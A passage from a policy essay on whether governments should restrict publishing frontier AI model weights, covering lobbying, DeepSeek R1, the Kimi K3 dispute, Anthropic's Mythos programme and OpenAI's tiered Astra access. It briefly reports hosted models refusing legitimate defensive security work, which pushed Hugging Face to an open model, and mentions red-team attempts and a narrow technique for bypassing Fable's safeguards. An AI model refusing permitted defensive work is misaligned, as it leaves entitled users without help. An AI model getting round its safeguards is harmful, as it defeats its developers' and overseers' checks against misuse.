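- whether a download for thousands of approved users counts as publication;
- how developers protect unpublished weights, since a theft in one country can release the model in all of them;
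- how inspectors check training runs and test results without obtaining the weights themselves;
- what happens to a country that breaks the agreement, and when a restriction ends because the capability is already public;
- how countries without frontier developers get reliable hosted access, so that they have less reason to support open release.

A breach of an international agreement against publishing weights would be easy to detect, because the download would be public. Publication could not be reversed by then, so the agreement would depend on inspections before release. It would also have to include every country whose developers could soon train a covered model, because a developer in any country left out could make a model's weights available worldwide.

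### Can an imperfect ban buy time?

Supporters of restrictions can accept most of this and still argue that a delay is worthwhile. Seger and colleagues had suggested delaying some releases, as had OpenAI. In a comment that NTIA quoted, Anthony Barrett proposed that developers start with restricted access and publish the weights only if no substantial risks appear over a long enough period.

Withholding a model's weights helps if defenders can use the delay to prepare. Suppose they need D months of access to the model to do so, and somebody else will publish an equal one in L months. If the developer publishes the weights at once, people are exposed for D months. If it gives defenders access but withholds the weights, people are exposed for D − L months, or not at all if L is at least as long as D.

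A six-month delay gives defenders enough time if they need four months. If they need nine, people are exposed for three months instead of nine. If they need five years, for example to build better defences against pandemics, the exposure falls only from 60 months to 54. Delay therefore solves more of the problem for software flaws than for biological weapons, though six months may still matter a lot when the possible harm is a pandemic.

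The calculation holds only if the government acts before the first release, nobody steals the weights, and no equal model is already public. The provider's safeguards must keep most attackers from using the hosted version in the meantime, and defenders need access to the model. D must also include the time repairs take to reach users, since attackers can use that gap, as in the Firefox study.

The best objection to a ban is that withholding the weights may slow down defenders, some of whom work with open models, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Suppose defenders need nine months with hosted access but only five with the weights. If an equally capable open model appears three months later, withholding leaves people exposed for six months, compared with five under immediate publication. The two are equal if the lag is four months, and withholding is better if it is longer. The measured lag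 for hacking is four to seven months, so on these invented figures a ban would do at least as well as immediate publication. If defenders with the weights needed only two months, a ban would do no better even with a seven-month lag.

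## Why were mandates mostly not adopted?

By the end of 2025, the US federal government, California, the UK and the EU had neither banned the publication of frontier models' weights nor adopted a presumption that they should stay private. The main reason is probably that evidence of harm was weak, which left officials without a strong case for restrictions that had obvious drawbacks. Organised opposition made those drawbacks harder to ignore, and after January 2025 the White House wanted more American open models because of competition with China. These explanations work less well for milder mandates, since California's legislature and the EU both passed rules on much the same evidence.

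### Inconclusive evidence favoured the existing rules

Developers could already publish weights legally, so anyone who wanted to restrict them had to persuade a government to act. This was difficult with the evidence available in 2024. NTIA gave insufficient evidence as its main reason for advising against restrictions that July. Eighteen people from AI companies, universities and civil society groups, with very different views on open models, reached a similar judgement the same month in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024). The paper found no compelling evidence that any major AI company had published an open model that it clearly should have withheld. It called this conclusion tentative, since nobody had a good way to measure a model's overall effect.

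Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 report on withholding some models, was among the eighteen. She hadn't changed her mind, since her earlier report was about future models, and Bateman and colleagues also supported "precautionary friction", such as staged release or structured access, for models whose dangers could outpace the available safeguards. But they expected most of those models to come later and left open where to draw the line, which gave legislators little to act on immediately.

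Researchers at CSET observed that when the effects of open models are unclear, people often emphasise the risks or benefits in the area they already prioritise. A security official could point out that nobody can recall a published model, while an investor could point to benefits for competition. No study at the time could show which concern should count for more.

### Who organised against restrictions

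Opposition was broad, and much of it came from people who were not selling AI models. In October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which gathered 1,821 signatures. It called the idea that only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Signatories included the security expert Bruce Schneier, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and a representative of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

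The signatories also included Yann LeCun of Meta, three people from Mistral and one from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Jean-Noël Barrot, France's digital minister, signed weeks before his government opposed binding EU rules for foundation models.

The signatories did not oppose all regulation, and they acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release open models. Mozilla wanted binding rules on AI, but in March 2024 it joined CDT and others in urging the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in deciding whether to regulate the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024).

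That August, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI wrote to California's legislators about SB 1047. They supported the bill's goals and its plan for public computing resources but objected to holding developers responsible for what users do (Mozilla, 2024). They argued that the developer of a word processor can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is fair for a model that helps criminals as little as a word processor does, but the main dispute was whether future models would help them more.

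Meta made the most prominent corporate case for open models. When it published Llama 2 in July 2023, it also released a statement of support whose signatories included staff of Nvidia, Hugging Face and a16z (Meta, 2023). A year later, Mark Zuckerberg argued in an open letter that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that keeping models closed would not stop China from stealing them.

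Investors lobbied hardest against mandates. In December 2023 Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, told a Senate forum that people often offered little or no data for claims about AI ending humanity (Casado, 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*). Two months later Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, told Axios (2024) that parts of President Biden's executive order, including its approach to open source, were obviously regulatory capture.

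a16z campaigned against SB 1047. It set up a website with a form letter for voters and the claim that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. It also hired one of Governor Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, according to *Lies and deception*, Lovely's critical account of the campaign. Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, argued in an interview with the firm that large companies with "armies of lawyers" would shape the bill's definitions and leave small companies out.

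Midha's argument fits the 2023 licensing proposals better than SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Large technology companies also lobbied against the bill. OpenAI, which stood to gain from any law that kept out competitors, opposed it in August 2024 and called for federal rules instead.

It is hard to establish how much the lobbying achieved. Fortune (2024) called Casado's part in the fight a "winning crusade", but Newsom gave other reasons for his veto and didn't mention open source. Andreessen Horowitz spent modestly for a firm that manages tens of billions of dollars. By late August 2025, it had reported $1.49 million in federal lobbying for the year (Alamalhodaei, 2025, *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*). Its access may have mattered more than its spending. By 2026, it had become a key adviser on AI to White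 House officials and Republican congressional aides (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy*).

### What each company stood to gain

Companies on both sides argued for policies that would help their own business.

| Company | Stated argument | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Open models spread innovation and let more people find flaws | Earns its money from advertising, and free models undercut rivals that sell access |
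| Nvidia | Open models widen access and help defenders | Sells more chips if many companies run their own models |
| a16z | Strict rules would entrench large companies | Invests in startups, many of which build on open models |
| OpenAI (2023) | The most capable models may need a licence | Sells hosted access, which open models compete with |
| Anthropic | Sufficiently capable models, open or closed, need mandatory testing | Sells hosted access and can afford tests more easily than a small team |

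The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* describes the interests of Meta and Nvidia. Doubters in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) had already suggested that Meta had come late to AI and was giving away a powerful model to weaken the leaders. Zuckerberg partly acknowledged the commercial logic by pointing out in his letter that selling access to models was not Meta's business.

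The two sides' interests help to predict when a company would change its position, but they don't show which side was right, because they roughly mirror each other. By 2026 Meta was keeping its large model, Muse Spark, proprietary. That August it returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a smaller series trained on Muse Spark's outputs. According to Fortune (2026), the company probably hoped the release would give it a political argument for government support.

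### Early supporters of licensing change sides

In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested that the US government consider licensing the most capable models. On 8 May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

OpenAI began moving away from licensing well before the new administration took office or DeepSeek released R1, although both gave Altman further reasons to do so. In March 2024, its comment to NTIA proposed voluntary assessments and no licence, and five months later it opposed SB 1047. By the 2025 hearing, it had also promised to publish an open-weight model, which a licensing regime could have delayed.

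Microsoft's position changed even more. In 2023 it proposed licences for highly capable models and the data centres that run them. In November 2024 it issued a joint policy statement with a16z that supported open-source AI. Neowin's *Microsoft and A16z offer policy ideas for AI startups* described this as surprising given Microsoft's close relationship with OpenAI.

With these changes, the proposals lost their most useful supporters. In 2023 a senator who wanted licensing could say that the industry's leading company had asked for it, but by mid-2025 a senator proposing it had to answer Altman's testimony. Still, company support had never been enough to pass a licensing law, and the remaining supporters included Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who introduced their testing bill four months after the hearing.

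### DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. The company reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1, then one of the best closed models, on several tests of mathematics and programming. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day. By the end of the month, Altman had written on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source.

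After the Chinese model R1 was released, restricting American weights could no longer keep models of that quality off private machines, because anyone could download R1. A restriction would also leave businesses and researchers that wanted open models with only foreign ones. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, counted at least five Chinese laboratories publishing models as good as or better than the best American open model. It concluded that the United States should publish more open models.

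Competition with China could also be a reason to withhold American model weights, since Chinese developers can learn from them. The senators' bill of December 2024, for example, had "Preserving American Dominance" in its title. R1 strengthened the case for openness mainly because it showed that China could compete even if American companies didn't publish their best models.

The Trump administration adopted this reasoning in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. A year earlier, NTIA had kept restrictions as an option for the future. The plan left the decision to publish to the developer, but directed the government to encourage the publication of American models, including by improving access to computing power for startups and academics. The administration argued that open models had strategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. It also wanted officials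 to test frontier systems for national security risks.

Some officials still wanted to restrict Chinese open models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four attempts in 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an official warning about Chinese AI laboratories.
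- The White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that used its powers over supply chains.

Colleagues who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped all four measures. None would have required an American developer to keep its weights private, so even the officials most worried about open models were no longer proposing the kind of mandate researchers had discussed in 2023.

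### Comparing the explanations

Officials who feared that hosted access would entrench large companies had a reason to protect open models. Others doubted that a ban on open models would survive in court or stop copies from spreading, so they expected serious drawbacks and little benefit. New leaders could also drop their predecessors' plans.

Each of the seven explanations fits at least one outcome and struggles with another.

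| Explanation | Where it fits best | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence of harm | Washington: NTIA gave this reason in July 2024 | California's legislature and the EU passed rules on similar evidence |
| Organised opposition | California: a loud campaign came before the veto | London: ministers dropped a bill that need not have restricted open weights |
| Fear of entrenching large companies | London: the Lords committee warned of this | California: Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models |
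| Competition with China | Washington: the AI Action Plan followed R1 | NTIA's advice and Newsom's veto both came before R1 |
| Doubts about enforcement | London: the Lords committee thought a ban probably wouldn't work | Brussels: the EU gave itself the power to withdraw models, although copies would remain |
| Change of government | Washington: Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 | NTIA advised against restrictions under Biden, and Labour's victory in Britain brought a promise of new rules |
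| Loss of early supporters | Washington: Altman opposed prior approval in May 2025 | California: the legislature passed SB 1047 although OpenAI opposed it |

Insufficient evidence best explains why nobody banned the publication of model weights. Even the legislators in Brussels and California, who were willing to act, made the strictest duties depend on a model's danger and didn't prohibit open release itself. The change of president explains much less than it seems to, because the order that Trump revoked had never restricted publication.

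Procedure seems to have had more influence on whether milder rules passed. The EU was already negotiating its AI Act when ChatGPT appeared, so supporters could add duties for foundation models to a law that was likely to pass anyway. Supporters in Congress needed a new law, which opponents could stop at many stages. In California the outcome depended on one governor, and under a different one the state might, starting in 2025, have limited the publication of dangerous models.

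The UK is the hardest case to explain. Labour had promised binding rules for only a handful of companies, several of which already cooperated with government testers. Neither the evidence about open weights nor competition with China is an obvious reason to abandon that promise. Ministers may simply have been unable to agree on what the bill should cover, which would explain the repeated delays at least as well.

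### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached American frontier performance at a much lower price. Within days the Trump administration was again considering restrictions on Chinese models. Axios reported that by then some officials who had stopped the 2025 attempts had left, and worries about cyberattacks had grown.

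Officials distinguished open models from copying. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, defended open-weight models but accused Moonshot of covertly distilling its model from the answers of Anthropic's Fable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, threatened sanctions over such copying.

Twenty-five companies and organisations answered on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft organised it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla and a16z. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. This is slightly overstated, since Microsoft resells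 access to OpenAI's models.

The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked the government to avoid premature restrictions and favoured protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict publication, as NTIA's advice had in 2024.

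OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that they had the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed that weekend, but Anthropic never did. By 3 August there were more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

The late signatures may not reflect what the companies wanted in private. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. OpenAI told the Times that open and closed models both had a role, and that progress in Chinese open models was a reason for a national framework.

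Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter in a company post on 27 July. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

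Amodei disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. He feared that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while preparing a defence would take years. He wanted testing to settle whether open models pose more risk, but said this would work only if the testing were global and included China.

His position is stricter than his rejection of bans suggests. *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Be Able to Block New Models* (Fiegerman, 2026) reports that he had argued in an essay that June that the government should be able to block the deployment of models that tests show to pose unacceptable risks. Officials could use that power to forbid the publication of a particular model's weights while leaving most open models alone. The power resembles the federal veto in the senators' bill of December 2024 and is much stronger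 than the testing requirement he described in July.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei accepted that a ban would shield American laboratories from competition but insisted that this had never been his goal. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thought that exempting less capable models, as Anthropic proposed, was the right way to limit the burden on small developers, but its *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) warns that AI laboratories shouldn't set the threshold alone.

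The administration retreated after the industry's protest and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder. On the day of the letter, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. By 20 November, officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

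This outcome suggests that organised opposition still mattered, and that it had grown stronger since 2023 with the addition of OpenAI and Microsoft. Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, due in September, was another restraint, and industry officials had expected no hard measures before then. Enforcement was also in doubt, since people could still download Chinese weights whatever Washington decided.

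The government was more willing to act where it had more control. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest hosted models, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). In November it tightened the rules on renting advanced American chips through foreign data centres, as ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports. For Chinese open models it was considering only a disclosure rule. A company such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, could keep using the model if it said so on its website.

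## Did the most capable models end up behind hosted access without a mandate?

The most capable models mostly did end up behind hosted access. From 2023 to 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept the weights of their strongest models private, although no law required it. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were also giving different users different levels of access to the same model, which is close to what Shevlane had proposed in 2022. But each company made this choice for itself, and Chinese developers kept publishing models that were only months behind.

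### Which models had published weights

| Year | Leading models with private weights | Leading models with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI), Claude 2 (Anthropic) | Llama 2 (Meta), Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral) |
| 2024 | o1 (OpenAI), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta), V3 (DeepSeek) |
| 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI), Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | R1 (DeepSeek), Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI), gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) |
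| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic), Muse Spark (Meta) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), GLM-5.3 (Zhipu), V4-Pro (DeepSeek) |

Developers of hosted models gave both safety and competition as reasons for secrecy, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing the model's size, architecture or training methods. It is hard to tell how much each reason mattered, since a company that sells access would want to keep its weights private even if releasing them were harmless.

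The way companies treat their old models suggests that commercial interests are a major reason for keeping models hosted. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says that leading laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. Many of those models are weaker than ones people can already download, so publishing them would probably add little risk. xAI is a partial exception, since it published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and of Grok 2.5, by then outdated, in August 2025.

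### What companies had promised

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to protect unreleased model weights from theft by outsiders and insiders, for example by limiting which employees could access them. Each company remained free to publish its weights, as Meta had done with Llama 2 three days earlier.

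The commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 went further. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. Publishing weights is a form of deployment, so a company would break this promise by publishing a model that was safe enough only with safeguards that users can remove. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a breach. The signatories included three companies that publish weights (Meta, Mistral and Zhipu), but not DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.

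Companies put these promises into practice through their safety frameworks. In 2024 Kembery and Reed found that Anthropic's was the only one to call for access controls and a tiered system. Mark Zuckerberg had said that Meta would stop open-sourcing its models if their abilities changed so much that releasing them would be irresponsible, but Meta had not explained how it would decide. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would not release a model that reached "high" risk until it had reduced that risk. This is a capability threshold for release, though Meta sets it and judges whether a model has crossed it.

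### Claude Mythos

Limiting who may use a hosted model is better evidence of concern about misuse than keeping its weights private, because a company that turns away paying customers gives up revenue. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations. Anthropic said in the announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

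Anthropic chose eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model through Anthropic's API or a cloud service, and in *Project Glasswing* Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to cover the cost.

Project Glasswing was a practical test of the argument that withholding a model gives defenders time. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But checking, disclosing and fixing the flaws had become the slowest step. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how much the delay helped.

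On 2 June Anthropic expanded the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It worked with the US government and others before the expansion, but set the entry requirements itself. Its list had about 200 organisations, and it acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

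In the same post, Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Within ten days it had released Fable 5, which offers the public similar abilities behind safeguards, and Mythos 5 for vetted organisations. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers took part in thousands of hours of attempts to break the new safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), but Anthropic decided when the safeguards were good enough.

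By November the public and restricted versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to check for misuse.

### Two interventions from Washington

In June 2026, the US government twice limited who could use a hosted model. In one case, a directive that Anthropic received on 12 June barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. It understood that officials were worried about a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models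 could also find.

About 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government.

Officials requested, but did not order, that OpenAI offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. OpenAI agreed, but in a blog post quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use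 Them*, it objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". The limits ended in early July. A White House official denied that the government had given its approval, saying OpenAI didn't need permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The directive was a mandate, and the request worked much like one while it lasted. But neither required a company to keep its weights private, since both companies already did. The government could cut off access within hours because the models were hosted.

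### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model can reach this level by finding unknown flaws and building working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI still released Astra to paying customers that month, but what it will do depends on who is using it.

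| User | What Astra does on cybersecurity tasks |
|---|---|
| Account that OpenAI considers high-risk | Refuses most tasks that could serve either attack or defence |
| Ordinary customer | Reviews and patches code, but refuses advanced tasks such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real |
| Approved defender in the Daybreak Blue programme | Also writes such exploits and carries out authorised test attacks |
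| Small group of "alpha testers" | Offered the advanced capabilities first |

*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the alpha testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Daybreak Blue is open to applications. Organisations apply for their teams, while individuals must verify their identity and turn on stronger account security.

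OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a large difference between these levels. In tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under the ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For test attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. OpenAI enforces the limits partly by running classifiers on its servers and suspending accounts.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for a public launch. Irregular, a security company and one of several outside organisations that had tested the model, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts did see Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system. The Critical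 rating therefore seems to rest more on OpenAI's tests than on Irregular's, and OpenAI reached the stricter conclusion.

Four private firms also tried to get past the safeguards and found no method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. In August, OpenAI had also promised to work with government agencies on testing. These checks are substantial, but OpenAI set the criteria and made the final decision.

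Tiered access can also disadvantage defenders who haven't been approved. Forlini reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight model against OpenAI's agents in July because Anthropic's models had refused to help. Strict safeguards on hosted models can therefore push legitimate users towards open-weight ones.

### How far the practice extends

Meta has moved towards its American rivals' practice of keeping their best models hosted. It published the weights of its main Llama models through Llama 4 in April 2025. That July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source as AI approached superintelligence. In 2026 the company kept Muse Spark hosted and resumed publishing weights with the smaller Muse Glimmer. OpenAI had also resumed publishing weights in 2025, with gpt-oss, but did not publish those of its best models.

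Chinese companies have gone further by publishing models close to the best they have. Their open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones, according to figures cited by the Manhattan Institute. Downloads don't measure capability, but the UK's tests found the best of these models only months behind the leading models in hacking. Hosted access is therefore the norm for the very best models but much less common for those just behind them.

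To get American laboratories to publish more, the Manhattan Institute proposes an exemption from competition law for companies that want to cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passed an independent risk evaluation. The newest models would stay hosted, but the public would get a regular supply of open ones, which current practice doesn't guarantee.

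### What the proposals of 2023 asked for

Companies have adopted the technical side of structured access much more fully than its governance.

| What researchers proposed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independent assessment | Partly in place: outsiders test leading models, but the developer usually decides on release |
| Guaranteed access for researchers | Not in place |
| Public criteria for access | Partly in place: companies publish some risk thresholds and eligibility rules |
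| Rules binding on every developer | Not in place for hosted access; the EU requires risk assessment of the most capable models |

Access criteria are clearer than in 2024, when Kembery and Reed complained that OpenAI didn't define a trusted party. Applicants now know they need a verified identity and a legitimate purpose. But outsiders can't easily check whether a company applies its rules fairly, especially when it won't name the organisations it has admitted.

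The lack of binding rules matters most for the safety argument, because Anthropic can choose who uses Mythos but can't stop a competitor from publishing an equally capable model. The EU's Code of Practice and the state laws in California and New York mostly let developers decide whether to publish.

Researchers who study AI safety have gained less than security teams. The new programmes mainly remove refusals for people doing cybersecurity or biology, which is much less than the research API Bucknall and Trager proposed. OpenAI's internal testers could read Astra's full reasoning, but its external interfaces don't provide it. Researchers also can't count on keeping access to a model. A researcher halfway through a study of Fable 5 on 12 June lost the model that evening, for reasons unrelated to the study.
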